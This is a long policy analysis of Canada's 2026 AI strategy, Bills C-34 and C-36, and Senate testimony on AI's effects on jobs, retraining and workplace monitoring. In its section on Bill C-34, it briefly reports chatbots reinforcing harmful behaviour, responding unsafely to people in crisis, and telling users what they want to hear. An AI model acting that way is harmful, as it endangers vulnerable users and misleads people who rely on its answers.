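Canadian companies must use AI to get those gains, but only 12% of businesses used it to produce goods or services between mid-2024 and mid-2025. The government puts the share at about 8% among small and medium-sized companies, compared with 18% in France, 26% in Germany and up to 42% in the Nordic countries. The gap is probably real, but the comparison may exaggerate it because the European figures appear to come from Eurostat, which surveys only businesses with at least ten employees. Very small businesses tend to use AI less.

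Delay can also lead to deaths. At St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, a system called CHARTWatch monitors patients' vital signs and other data and warns staff hours before someone is likely to deteriorate. The strategy cites a study in which unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26% after the hospital started using it. The researchers compared periods before and after, so other changes at the hospital may explain part of the drop. Still, a law that delayed such a system by two years would harm patients, and they would be harder to identify than people harmed by a biased algorithm.

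The second part of the economic case is Canada's dependence on foreign suppliers. Canadian researchers train models on foreign cloud platforms, and much of the government's own work runs on infrastructure that Canada does not own. A foreign government could restrict access to these services, or a company could withdraw them. Meta similarly blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada in 2023 to avoid a law that would have made it pay publishers. A country with its own suppliers would be less likely to lose services when it regulates, so investment now could make stronger rules possible later.

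The adoption-first approach also has a respectable basis in human rights law. A government that raises productivity and trains people to use AI can fairly claim to be carrying out Article 6 of the UN treaty. But the article also requires conditions that safeguard people's fundamental political and economic freedoms, so growth does not excuse a failure to protect them.

The government argues that adoption depends on trust, which it calls "the north star of this strategy", because people will not use technology they consider dangerous. The social affairs committee argues for a comprehensive law on similar grounds, but ministers think they can earn trust without a general AI act, through privacy and online safety laws, standards and better public understanding.

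Trust may matter less to businesses than the government suggests. The government calls low literacy and low trust the "binding constraints" on adoption, but it also cites a Statistics Canada finding that 78% of the businesses not using AI don't see how it would benefit their goods or services. The government thinks these businesses need practical examples, though some may be right that AI wouldn't help them. In either case, a new privacy law would not persuade a hairdresser who sees no use for AI to buy it, and she isn't holding back because Canada lacks an AI act.

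### Money and targets in AI for All

Carney launched the strategy on June 4, 2026. Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) puts the strategy's spending at more than $2 billion, including both new and previously announced measures. The largest sums go to companies.

| Commitment | Sum |
|---|---|
| Affordable Canadian computing power for smaller companies | $700 million |
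| Financing from the Business Development Bank of Canada for smaller companies that adopt AI | $500 million |
| Regional programs for adopting and selling AI | $500 million |
| A growth fund that can buy stakes in Canadian AI companies | $500 million |
| A first "AI mission", to improve health | $200 million |
| Two projects to link health data | $200 million |
| Help for the national AI institutes to turn research into businesses | $130 million |
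| The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which evaluates models and studies risks | $50 million |
| Support for artists and other creators who use AI | $50 million |
| Digital skills for schoolchildren and their teachers | $30 million |

The Safety Institute receives a tenth as much funding as the regional adoption programs. But spending is a poor measure of protection, since a strict law may cost the government very little.

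The main target is for 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, five times the current share and well above today's level in any European country the strategy mentions. The government also promises free basic training for everyone, access to AI agents for all post-secondary students, and up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and work placements for young people by 2031. Half of these would come through two existing programs, one for student placements and one for summer jobs.

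Some of the strategy's headline numbers are inconsistent or poorly explained. The government hopes to help create "up to 250,000" jobs through AI adoption by 2031, but elsewhere it projects "over 250,000". Neither figure subtracts the jobs that AI might eliminate. The strategy also equates a 3% rise in GDP with nearly $200 billion, although 3% of Canada's current GDP is about $100 billion. The larger figure may cover several years or assume a much bigger economy, but the government does not explain it. The Canadian Press, in CFJC Today's *5 things you need to know about Canada’s new AI strategy* (2026), called the document "light on timelines and details".

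The government wants "pro-worker" AI that helps people do their jobs without replacing them. It cites an OECD survey in seven countries in which 80% of the manufacturing and finance workers who used AI said it had improved their performance. That is encouraging, but a survey of people at work leaves out anyone who has already lost a job to the technology. The strategy also creates no rule requiring employers to choose software that helps workers over software that replaces them.

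### Bill C-34 and the chatbot companies

Six days after launching the strategy, the government introduced Bill C-34. To justify the bill, the government says in *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* that voluntary action by digital services "has not kept pace" with online harms, and that chatbots sometimes reinforce harmful behaviour or respond unsafely to people in difficulty.

Bill C-34 is best known for barring children under 16 from holding accounts on certain social media services. A service could apply for an exemption by showing its product is safe for children. Chatbot companies would have a separate "duty to act responsibly". According to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*, they would have to reduce the risk that a chatbot communicates harmful content or behaves harmfully, and disclose their thresholds for reporting a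 crisis. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) also lists duties to intervene in a crisis and a ban on chatbots posing as humans.

Companies now decide for themselves how their chatbots respond when, for example, a teenager says she plans to hurt herself. The bill would require them to have measures for such a crisis, and a new Digital Safety Commission could audit them, order them to change their practices and fine them. This would affect chatbots wherever their makers are based, so long as the commission could enforce its orders abroad.

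Parliament has not yet passed the bill. The House debated it in October, and the Commons heritage committee began hearings in November. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that, as of December 5, the committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so the responsible minister, Marc Miller, can largely decide which amendments succeed. The Senate would then have to consider the bill.

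Much would still depend on the commission, which does not exist yet. Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objected in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that the bill leaves dozens of important questions to later regulations and sets no criteria or deadline for exemptions from the age limit. Geist also quoted Jacob Mantle, a Conservative MP, who told the House that by the government's own estimates the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start operating. If Parliament passed the bill in the spring of 2027, the details might not be settled until well into 2028.

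One government MP replied that putting everything into the bill would make it 1,500 pages long, which Geist found implausible. A better defence is that a regulator can revise detailed rules as chatbots change, while a statute may take years to amend. AIDA left "high-impact" undefined for the same reason, but the bill still failed.

The safety advocates Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, of AI Governance and Safety Canada, and Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist, both called the bill a good first step (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation*). Tessari L'Allié thought its effect would depend heavily on the details. Leyton-Brown wanted the government to go further on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. The digital rights group OpenMedia told the heritage committee that the commission needed more independence and that companies'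 safety plans should include protection for rights (Schuler, *OpenMedia to CHPC*). Including rights in safety plans would bring the bill closer to a human rights-based approach, because a company could otherwise make a service safer for children by collecting far more data about everyone.

Solomon recognised this problem when he appeared before the Senate in April. In *Senator Muggli questions the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation*, he asked how a company could verify a child's age without obtaining the information the government wants to protect. He said solutions existed, but ran out of time before describing them. He also told senators that "safety underpins all the work" on the strategy, and pointed to separate legislation to criminalise the sharing of sexual deepfakes without consent.

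### Privacy and transparency

The government introduced Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, on June 15. The bill is the government's third attempt since 2020 to replace the private-sector privacy law, and, as Miller Thomson notes, it leaves out C-27's AI framework. It would still require organisations to explain automated predictions, recommendations or decisions that could have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. The bill also recognises privacy as a fundamental right and, according to Gowling WLG, allows penalties of up to $25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater, for certain offences.

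The woman who applied to the bank could therefore learn something about why the software ranked her low, but the woman who applied to the clothing shop probably could not, because federal privacy law covers job applicants only at federally regulated employers. AIDA would have required much more than an explanation after the event, because the company would have had to look for the bias itself.

Critics dislike the choice of regulator even more. C-36 would move private-sector enforcement from the independent Privacy Commissioner to an enlarged version of the commission proposed in C-34. In *Fix Bill C-36*, OpenMedia objects that this body would report to Solomon, who is also responsible for attracting AI investors. Civil society made the same complaint about AIDA. In the bill's favour, the commission could issue binding orders and impose penalties itself, whereas C-27 split these functions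 among three bodies. But because the two bills share a regulator, trouble with one could delay the other.

The Canadian Civil Liberties Association argues in *Proposed Bill C-36 Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* that many of the bill's supposed improvements, such as the right to have data deleted, restate protections more than 25 years old. Even if so, the higher penalties might make companies take the old protections more seriously.

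In July the government opened another consultation, this time on AI transparency. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ottawa launches public consultations on AI transparency* (2026) describes its five subjects: labelling AI-generated content, telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, publishing information about how systems work, reporting serious incidents, and tracking AI agents that act on a user's behalf. Under the discussion paper, organisations that use AI would share responsibility for transparency with developers. An employer might have to tell applicants what its software does, what personal data it uses and how people oversee it.

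These ideas come closer to a general AI law than anything in the two bills. Incident reports in particular could show regulators which harms are common. The consultation closed on September 23, and the government does not appear to have proposed legislation since.

### The threat of American retaliation

Martin Kwan briefly warned that copying the EU could bring American trade retaliation. According to the Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights' *Evidence* (2026), he said he was no expert on EU regulation and gave no example. Canada's digital services tax, which fell mainly on large American technology companies, is a good example. President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax in June 2025, and Carney's government dropped it two days later, just before the first payments were due.

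Canada sends most of its exports to the United States, so a U.S. tariff could eliminate many jobs in industries unrelated to AI. A car worker laid off because of a dispute over AI rules would have good reason to ask whose economic security the government had protected. The risk is also hard to estimate, because a president can impose a tariff far out of proportion to the rule that provoked it.

The trade agreement between Canada, the United States and Mexico also creates a legal risk. It generally bars each country from demanding access to a company's source code, or the algorithms in it, as a condition of selling software there. A regulator may still demand access for a specific investigation or inspection. A law that required every developer to hand over its code before release could breach the agreement, but one that let a regulator examine a particular suspect system probably would not.

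So the trade argument is more about how Canada should write an AI law than whether it should have one. Washington has little reason to care whether a Canadian bank compares how hiring software ranks men and women before using it. It is much more likely to object to fines on American developers, but the Canadian government has already accepted that risk in C-34 and C-36, which would both allow penalties against them. If ministers think the risk is acceptable for chatbots and privacy but not for hiring software, they have not yet explained why.

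### Who the government listened to

Solomon started work on the strategy in September 2025 with a 30-day "national sprint" of public consultation and an expert task force. Civil society groups and academics protested in an open letter that October, and the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives accuses the government of rushing the job and favouring business. Groups outside government then held their own People's Consultation on AI.

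The government replies that it received more than 11,000 submissions and heard from workers, Indigenous leaders and environmental groups as well as entrepreneurs. That is a lot for 30 days, but it shows only that many people could take part, not that their views changed the result. Respondents to both consultations chose to take part, so neither consultation can establish what most Canadians want. The government's better answer to its critics is that it made protection the first of the strategy's six pillars and introduced two bills with binding duties within eleven days of publishing the strategy.

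Unions have since gained a regular channel through the new AI and Labour Advisory Council, which includes representatives from 12 unions and first met in September 2026. Solomon, Secretary of State for Labour John Zerucelli and Senator Hassan Yussuff are also members. At that first meeting, CUPE asked for changes to C-36 that would ban continuous monitoring of workers, facial and emotion recognition at work, and automated decisions about discipline and dismissal. It also wanted employers to consult unions before introducing AI, and better employment insurance for workers who lose their jobs.

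The government can point to the council, which only advises, as evidence that workers have the voice the strategy promised. Even if ministers accepted every change CUPE wants in C-36, the new protections would cover only federally regulated workers.

### The committee's concerns and the government's measures

Solomon's department has spending programs to offer the committee now. The rules in C-34 and C-36 are still proposals, so the table shows what the government's plan would cover if Parliament passed them.

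| The committee's concern | Federal measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer entry-level jobs for young people | Training, jobs and work placements | Any duty on employers to keep hiring beginners |
| Deeper inequality, anti-Black violence and misogynoir | C-34 and a bill against sexual deepfakes; AI training in jobs dominated by women | Tests for bias against Black women in particular |
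| Workplace surveillance | Privacy rules in C-36 for federally regulated workers | Most workplaces, and the bans CUPE wants |
| Algorithmic discrimination | Explanations of significant automated decisions in C-36 | A duty to test for bias before use |
| Lack of accountability | A commission with powers to audit and fine | AI systems that fall outside both bills |
| Replacement of trusted professionals | Duties on chatbot companies in C-34 | A school's or clinic's decision to replace a person |

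The largest omission is discrimination. The government acknowledges in its strategy that AI will make "consequential decisions" about people in hiring, lending and health care, and it promises to protect vulnerable groups from algorithmic bias. But the legal actions it lists there concern privacy, online safety and elections. The government already requires federal departments to assess their own automated decision systems. It proposes no equivalent for private employers, although the Canadian Human Rights Commission has asked for assessments before use.

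Ministers could defend this choice on the grounds that, before C-34, few rules dealt specifically with what a chatbot says to a child, while human rights law has forbidden biased hiring for decades, whatever tool the employer uses. A government with limited time in Parliament might sensibly start where there are fewer rules. The strength of this defence depends on how well the existing law works.

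## Whether AI is costing Canadians jobs, and whose

The federal government wants 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, but its strategy does not estimate how many jobs would disappear as a result. The committee had no estimate either. In the Senate's published summary, the committee called the net effect on jobs inconclusive, after hearing forecasts that ranged from permanent replacement to a large rise in employment.

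### What the witnesses expected

Martin Kwan gave the Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights one of the bleakest forecasts on April 20. He said the gradual replacement of people by AI and robots was "inevitable", many job losses would be permanent, and machines were taking over work faster than people could learn new skills.

Evelyn Forget predicted that the total number of jobs would rise "very dramatically", because AI would make the economy far more productive. She also expected many people to lose their jobs and lack the skills for the new ones, so Canada would have high unemployment and labour shortages at the same time. She worried most about mid-career workers, who are harder to retrain than young people, and about people with disabilities or weak literacy and numeracy.

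Kwan and Forget agree that AI will displace people but disagree about whether enough new work will follow. Employment has grown through two centuries of mechanisation, which supports Forget's view that it will. But past machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to work that machines couldn't do. Mark Daley, a computer scientist at Western University, told the same hearing that AI companies now rent out thinking capacity. Past employment growth may not be a reliable guide if AI can learn the new jobs as fast as displaced workers can.

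Employers disagreed too. Shelby Austin, who runs Arteria AI, told the Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights (2026) on April 13 that technology was already displacing workers at record levels and that Canadians did not realise how much unemployment was coming. Two weeks later, Mohamad Yaghi of Farm Credit Canada told the committee that AI on farms does work nobody is doing. Farms had 28,000 unfilled positions in 2022, which cost them $3.5 billion in lost sales, and many no longer get visits from an agronomist. Software that answers a farmer's questions about soil does not displace an agronomist on those farms, but it could make an employer less likely to hire one. Austin and Yaghi both represent organisations that supply AI software, so commercial interest alone does not explain their disagreement.

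Mahtab Laghaei and Viet Vu of the Dais, a think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University, had studied job postings and had the most direct Canadian evidence of any witnesses. Laghaei said that AI would not cause mass unemployment and had not yet reduced the availability of junior roles, though employers would want beginners to have different skills. Samir Chhabra of the federal industry department told the Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights (2026) that the government was monitoring the expected effects closely. He described programs but gave no estimate of jobs lost or gained.

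### Where the witnesses' figures came from

Austin said that Goldman Sachs predicts 300 million jobs will disappear, and thought this was probably conservative. The figure comes from a March 2023 report in which the bank's economists estimated that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs worldwide to automation. They added up fractions of jobs, so ten people who could each have a tenth of their work automated count as one job. They also expected AI to assist most of the affected workers rather than replace them, so the report does not support a forecast of 300 million job losses.

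Yaghi cited a Statistics Canada finding from 2024 that only 6% of businesses using AI had cut employment because of it. Only about 6% of businesses used AI, so roughly four in every thousand had cut jobs because of it. But the survey counted each business once, whether it was a bank with thousands of staff or a small bakery. Daley warned the senators about another gap, "the job that is never posted". A company that decided not to hire next year's graduates could truthfully report that it had cut nobody.

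The Canadian Union of Public Employees said AI is twice as likely to affect jobs dominated by women. This matches research by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, which reported in 2023 that generative AI could automate more than twice as large a share of women's jobs as of men's. Daley quoted the ILO's newer figures for high-income countries, where jobs at the highest risk of automation account for 9.6% of women's employment and 3.5% of men's. If Canada matched those averages, nearly a million women and under 400,000 men would hold such jobs.

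The ILO's researchers based this result on a Polish list of nearly 30,000 tasks in different occupations. They asked workers and experts to score how far AI could automate a sample of the tasks, then used an AI model to extend the scores to the rest. Clerical occupations scored highest, and women do most clerical work. The scores measure what the technology could do, but whether an employer buys it depends on its price, the cost of mistakes and what customers will accept.

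Women may also get less help from AI. In *When AI Met Gender*, a report for King's College London, Seo and Chung argue that women use generative AI less, partly because they rate their own competence lower and see more risk in it, and that caring for others leaves them less time to learn it. Colleagues may also judge women less competent when they do use it. The report offers a theory of how these disadvantages reinforce each other and does not measure job losses, but it suggests that counting exposed jobs could understate the difference in how AI affects men and women.

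### A finance adviser's week

Laghaei gave the example of a junior personal finance adviser. Before AI, the adviser worked out alone which products to recommend to a client. Now a system instantly suggests products based on data about past clients, while the adviser supplies judgment and deals with the client.

The hours below are invented, but they show why one job can be exposed to AI, helped by it and replaced by it.

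| Task | Hours a week without AI | Hours a week with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing products and drafting recommendations | 12 | 4 |
| Forms and client records | 8 | 3 |
| Routine emails | 4 | 1 |
| Meeting clients | 12 | 12 |
| Going over cases with a senior adviser | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 24 |

AI can do part of the first three tasks, which take 24 of the 40 hours, so 60% of the adviser's time is exposed. The software saves 16 hours. If she spends them on more clients, AI has helped her, and she can serve two-thirds more people.

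Suppose the firm has ten such advisers. Work that used to take them 400 hours now takes 240, which is enough to occupy six people. All ten stay busy if lower fees bring in two-thirds more clients, but if the number of clients does not change, the firm can do without four of them. The exposure score would be the same in both cases because the technology is the same.

David Lie thought business leaders lacked imagination on this point. He wanted them to ask what the same number of workers could achieve with AI, instead of how few could maintain today's output. A firm with unmet demand has good reason to follow his advice, but one whose market isn't growing may make more money by cutting staff.

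The four advisers the firm can do without are probably junior, because the tasks that shrink most are the ones beginners practise on. Daley called this beginner work the "apprenticeship layer" of a profession. A firm that stops hiring beginners saves money immediately, but in ten years it will need senior advisers whom nobody has trained. Each firm can hope that its competitors will train them, so firms may hire too few beginners even when the industry as a whole would gain from training more.

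### How many Canadian jobs are exposed

In a 2024 study, Tahsin Mehdi and René Morissette of Statistics Canada used May 2021 census data to sort employees aged 18 to 64 into three groups. About 31% had jobs that were highly exposed to AI and relatively unlikely to be complemented by it, such as many clerical and computing jobs. Another 29% had highly exposed jobs in which AI was more likely to assist workers, such as teaching and medicine. The remaining 40% had less exposed jobs, including many in construction and the trades.

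The study does not show that AI threatens 31% of Canadian jobs. Mehdi and Morissette called an occupation highly exposed if it scored above the median occupation, so roughly half of all occupations would qualify whatever AI could do. They judged complementarity partly by features such as responsibility for other people's health and how serious errors would be. These features make full automation less likely today, but employers and regulators could decide to trust software with more of this work.

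Earlier waves of automation mostly threatened routine and manual work, but the more educated Canadians in this study tended to have jobs more exposed to AI. University-educated programmers may therefore have reason to worry, as well as bank tellers.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Estimates of exposure to AI are a kind of forecast. To find out whether jobs have disappeared, economists compare employment in more and less exposed work before and after generative AI arrived in late 2022.

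Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University did this in 2025 with payroll records covering millions of American workers. Among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, employment fell by 13% relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar fall. The comparison controlled for changes at each employer, so a bad year at one company could not explain the result. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

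This is the best evidence for the committee's warning about entry-level work, but it may have another explanation. American technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, and cutbacks often affect beginners first. The Stanford economists found a similar pattern after they excluded technology firms and computing jobs, which makes that explanation less convincing but does not rule it out.

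Two Harvard researchers, Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger, compared companies instead of occupations. They used online career profiles and job postings from about 285,000 American firms, and counted a firm as an AI adopter if it had advertised for someone to bring generative AI into its operations. Junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms from early 2023, mainly because adopters hired fewer juniors rather than dismissing more. Senior employment kept growing. Adopters may differ from other firms in other ways, so this study cannot prove that AI caused the decline either, but its result is consistent with the Stanford study's.

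In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, teachers and software developers, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after chatbots became available, they could rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than about 2%. Workers reported saving about 3% of their time. In the United States, researchers at the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution looked at the mix of occupations across the economy up to 2025 and found no clear disruption since the release of ChatGPT.

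These results can all be true. If young people in the most exposed occupations make up 2% of a workforce, a 13% fall in their employment reduces total employment by about 0.25%. That would be a serious loss for the people concerned but would barely show in national statistics. An average across all ages could also hide losses among beginners if experienced workers gained.

The studies that found little effect mostly measured people using chatbots that answered questions. By spring 2026, as Daley told senators, AI agents could inspect files, run software and test their own work, and Austin said use had soared after new models came out. A finding of little effect in 2024 is therefore weak evidence about 2027. Still, news reports from the summer of 2026 did not describe mass job losses. *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that American experts thought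 changed tasks might matter more than mass unemployment, and that two U.S. senators, one from each party, were seeking better data.

Experienced workers may also lose jobs to AI. Hale (2026), in *New report claims older, more educated tech workers could be most at risk*, described a Californian report that found AI-related unemployment hitting higher-level, more educated technology workers hardest. Both this and the Stanford findings could be true, though they seem to conflict, because a company can stop hiring graduates and also lay off expensive senior staff. Forget similarly described firms cutting both beginners and experienced workers whom they find hard to retrain. California's technology industry is too unusual to represent Canada's whole labour market.

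AI could hurt wages even if people keep their jobs. When software lets a beginner write a competent contract, experience in doing so becomes less scarce, and employers may pay less for it. Hale (2026), in *Study provides 'early evidence' that AI could be holding back US wage growth*, reported on research suggesting that AI may already be having this kind of effect. The Danish results suggest otherwise, at least up to 2024. If the American finding holds up, counting jobs alone will miss part of the damage to economic security.

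### The rise in youth unemployment

The committee heard that the unemployment rate for young Canadians had risen from 10% in 2022 to 13.8% in 2025. According to International Business Times' *Many Young People Think AI Is Taking Their Jobs* (2026), more than a quarter of young people think AI is causing job losses, although measured losses remain small.

Starting the comparison in 2022 exaggerates the change. In the spring of that year Canadian employers were recovering from the pandemic and had nearly a million vacancies, so young people found work more easily than usual. By the spring of 2025 vacancies had fallen by about half.

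The timing also weakens the case that AI is to blame. Most of the increase in youth unemployment had happened by 2024, when the rate reached about 13% and few Canadian businesses were using AI. Some employers may have hired less because they expected AI to do the work later, and employees may have used chatbots without telling anyone. But unemployment also rose among young people looking for jobs in shops and restaurants, where chatbots do little of the work.

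Several other things happened in those years:

- The Bank of Canada raised its main interest rate from 0.25% to 5% between March 2022 and July 2023, which discouraged spending and hiring.
- Canada's population grew by 3.2% in 2023, largely because of temporary residents, many of whom were students or young workers competing for the same first jobs.
- American tariffs and the threat of more made employers cautious in 2025.

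Young people usually lose out first when hiring slows, because they are looking for their first jobs and have little seniority if layoffs come. Their unemployment rate rose by a similar amount in a single year during the 2009 recession, long before generative AI. Teresa Scassa told senators that some students were seeing far fewer openings in their fields, but she also warned that the pandemic, AI and trade troubles overlapped too much to predict the full effects with certainty.

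None of this rules out AI as a cause. If AI reduced jobs for young programmers while lower interest rates created jobs for young builders, the national rate might not change. Separating the causes requires a comparison like the one the Stanford economists made, using Canadian data on age, occupation and employer.

### Kwan's argument that Canada must act early

Kwan reads the treaty right to work as requiring action before people lose their jobs, so uncertainty about the numbers would not justify waiting. He also noted that the Supreme Court has called work one of the most fundamental aspects of a person's life, and has held that Canada's human rights treaties should inform how judges read the Charter.

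He is right about the treaty, since the guidance and training it calls for are most useful before someone loses a job. The UN experts who monitor it also expect each country to have a national employment strategy.

The court cases are less helpful to him. In the 1989 case *Slaight Communications v. Davidson*, a radio station had unjustly dismissed a salesman, and an adjudicator ordered it to give him a factual reference letter and say nothing more to employers who asked about him. The station objected that this violated its freedom of expression. The Supreme Court upheld the order, and Chief Justice Brian Dickson cited the treaty right to work as a reason protecting the salesman was important enough to limit the station's speech.

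So the treaty helped defend something a public official had already done under a statute, but it did not make the government do anything new. If Parliament required banks to retrain tellers before replacing them, and a bank challenged the law under the Charter, Kwan's argument could help the government's lawyers. It would be much less help to a teller asking a court to order Parliament to pass such a law.

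Dickson's remark that work is fundamental has a similar history. He wrote it in 1987, in a dissent about public employees' right to strike. Majorities of the Court later adopted it in cases about how much notice employers owe people they dismiss and how decently they must treat them, where it helped workers who already had a legal claim.

Courts have been reluctant to order governments to provide economic support. In the 1980s Quebec paid welfare recipients under 30 about a third of what it paid older people, unless they joined training or work programs. Louise Gosselin challenged the policy, and in 2002 the Supreme Court narrowly ruled against her. The majority left open the possibility that the Charter might one day require governments to guarantee a basic level of support, but held that her case did not justify requiring it. A graduate who can't get a first job because of AI would find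 it at least as hard to win a similar challenge.

The Charter's freedom of association protects collective bargaining, and since 2015 the Supreme Court has held that it also protects the right to strike. Senator Marilou McPhedran therefore went slightly too far on April 20 when she said that the Charter contains "no social and economic rights whatsoever". A union could bargain over AI and strike to back its demands, within the limits of labour law. That may be the most practical constitutional protection against being replaced by AI, but around 70% of Canadian employees have no union.

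Canadians can't take individual complaints to the UN's experts either, because Canada has not joined the optional protocol that would allow it. Kwan's duty exists in international law, but voters and Parliament are better placed than judges to enforce it.

### AI literacy and career guidance

Kwan's first priority was AI literacy, which he preferred to call awareness. He wanted people to understand how AI is changing the job market so they could plan their careers and act early, but he did not expect everyone to become an expert user. The Dais wanted a national strategy to teach AI literacy from kindergarten through high school.

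People can benefit from knowing how to use AI tools. Emmanuel Zangio told the Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights that AI had helped him, as a dyslexic student, to read, write and reach opportunities he would otherwise have missed. Brynjolfsson and two other economists found that an AI assistant helped more than 5,000 customer support agents resolve about 15% more problems an hour, with the largest gains among less experienced workers. But even if workers perform better, their employer may need fewer of them. Kwan himself admitted that literacy would not stop replacement. When Senator Paulette Senior asked for evidence that literacy worked, he said that losses to scams were falling in Asia, but he had no statistics with him, and a fall in scam losses would not show that literacy reduces unemployment.

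Career guidance is difficult because nobody knows which careers to recommend. Daley said he had no idea what the best jobs would be in five or ten years and told students to study something they loved. Guidance about current vacancies is more reliable. In a large French experiment, economists offered intensive job-search help to young unemployed graduates in some areas but not others. The help got some of them into lasting jobs sooner, but partly at the expense of other job seekers, as can happen when jobs are scarce. The gains disappeared within a year or so.

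### Retraining

Audrey Tang told the Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights that a right to learn means "training before displacement, not after". Once a bank teller has lost her job, she has to choose between studying and earning. If her employer trains her for other work before then, she can learn while still drawing a salary.

The evidence on retraining is mixed but fairly encouraging. The economists David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 evaluations of employment programs from around the world. They found that training did little in the first year, partly because people in class aren't looking for work, but had more positive effects after two or three years. A few American programs that train people for specific jobs in growing industries have done better, raising earnings by more than a tenth in randomised trials.

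Those programs chose their students carefully, often requiring basic reading and arithmetic and evidence of motivation. They may work less well for the people Forget was most worried about, who struggle with literacy and can't afford to stop working. Training also takes months or years. If Kwan is right that machines learn faster than people, AI will already be able to do the work that some graduates trained for by the time they finish.

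The government's training effort is small compared with the number of exposed workers. Chhabra pointed to $50 million in the 2024 budget for training in sectors that might face disruption. If a course costs $10,000, that pays for 5,000 people. Statistics Canada put about 4.2 million employees in the group most exposed to AI and least complemented by it. Most of them won't need retraining soon, but if one in a hundred did, that would be 42,000 people, and the money would cover about an eighth of them.

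Subsidised first jobs may help young people more than courses do. The Dais asked the government to keep funding student work placements, and AI for All promises more of them. A placement gives beginners the supervised experience that firms have become less willing to pay for. But some employers will collect a subsidy for a student they would have hired anyway, and a placement does not help much if no permanent job follows.

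### Income support

Vu thought existing programs such as Employment Insurance (EI) could cope if AI spread gradually. Forget disagreed. EI works best for people who lose a steady job, and less well for those who move between contracts.

Employment Insurance (EI) does even less for people who never got a first job. A claimant normally needs between 420 and 700 hours of insured work in the past year, depending on the local unemployment rate. A laid-off bank teller would probably qualify, but a new graduate who couldn't get hired at a bank would not. If AI reduces employment mainly by keeping people from entering a profession, as the American studies suggest, many of the people it harms will not qualify for EI.

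Forget proposed a guaranteed livable basic income, which would top up anyone's income to a set level without requiring officials to predict which industries AI will hit. She also warned that automated eligibility checks and online applications can shut out people who have trouble using them. A simpler program with automatic enrolment would shut out fewer people.

Forget had studied a 1970s basic income experiment in Dauphin, Manitoba, and found fewer hospital visits and more teenagers staying in school. In a recent American trial, 1,000 people on low incomes received US$1,000 a month for three years. On average, they worked a little over an hour less a week than a comparison group, and they did not end up in clearly better jobs. These results support Forget's claim that cash brings stability, but not the hope that people will use it to retrain for better work. A national program would also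 cost tens of billions of dollars a year. Both Forget and Daley said a basic income would not be enough on its own, and Daley added that many people find purpose in their work, which an income can't replace.

### Duties on employers

Kwan suggested treating mass job cuts like environmental damage, as a harm for which a company should be accountable to society. His model was ESG, the standards investors use to judge companies' environmental, social and governance records. Senior, who had used such standards in an earlier career, pointed out that they were voluntary. A company under pressure to cut costs could announce a responsible AI policy and still lay off its clerks.

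Governments could also impose firmer legal duties, such as requiring longer notice, consultation or an offer of retraining before an employer replaces people with AI. Swedish evidence suggests that workers who get longer notice of a layoff move to better-paid jobs, because they can search while still employed. But if dismissing people becomes too expensive, employers may hire fewer, and beginners would probably suffer most. A duty to give notice is less likely to discourage hiring than a ban on replacement, though neither would help graduates if employers don't advertise jobs for them to begin with.

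Two years before the Senate study, the House of Commons committee on human resources and skills recommended in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies for the Canadian Labour Force* (2024) that the employment and justice departments review whether federal labour legislation could protect diverse workers' rights as AI spreads. Such a review would cover the bank teller's employer but not the clothing shop. Parliament would still have to decide afterwards what a bank owes a teller whose work a machine can do.

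## Whether existing law protects people from monitoring and biased decisions

Human rights law already forbids biased hiring, but Martin Kwan told the Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights that applicants may never learn that bias affected their applications. In most provinces, no privacy statute covers the average private-sector employee, so none limits how employers track these workers.

### How tracking software produces a score

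CUPE warned the senators about "bossware", software that lets employers monitor keystrokes, listen to conversations and track workers' movements and emotions. Teresa Scassa added that AI can rate the tone of people's messages and how engaged they seem.

A simple tracking program records each keystroke and click, turns the record into a score such as "active minutes", and flags anyone who falls below a target. Suppose an insurance clerk works 450 minutes a day, and the software counts a minute as active only if she touches her keyboard or mouse. She has 300 active minutes, or 67%, which is below the 75% target. But she also spent an hour on the phone with customers, and counting that hour would have raised her score to 80%. A colleague who dictates his letters because of a hand injury could score far lower than she does.

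A manager who sees only the flags might reprimand both of them. Scassa thought AI agents could soon send the reprimands themselves, without accounting for circumstances such as a worker's sick child at home. The British Joint Committee on Human Rights also heard about AI that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause.

Tracking software is sometimes right about a worker, as in a 2023 case in British Columbia. A tribunal ordered an accountant to repay about $1,500 in wages because the software could not match about 50 hours on her timesheets to any work. She said she had been working from printed documents, but the software also recorded printing, and the tribunal found that she had printed too little to explain those hours.

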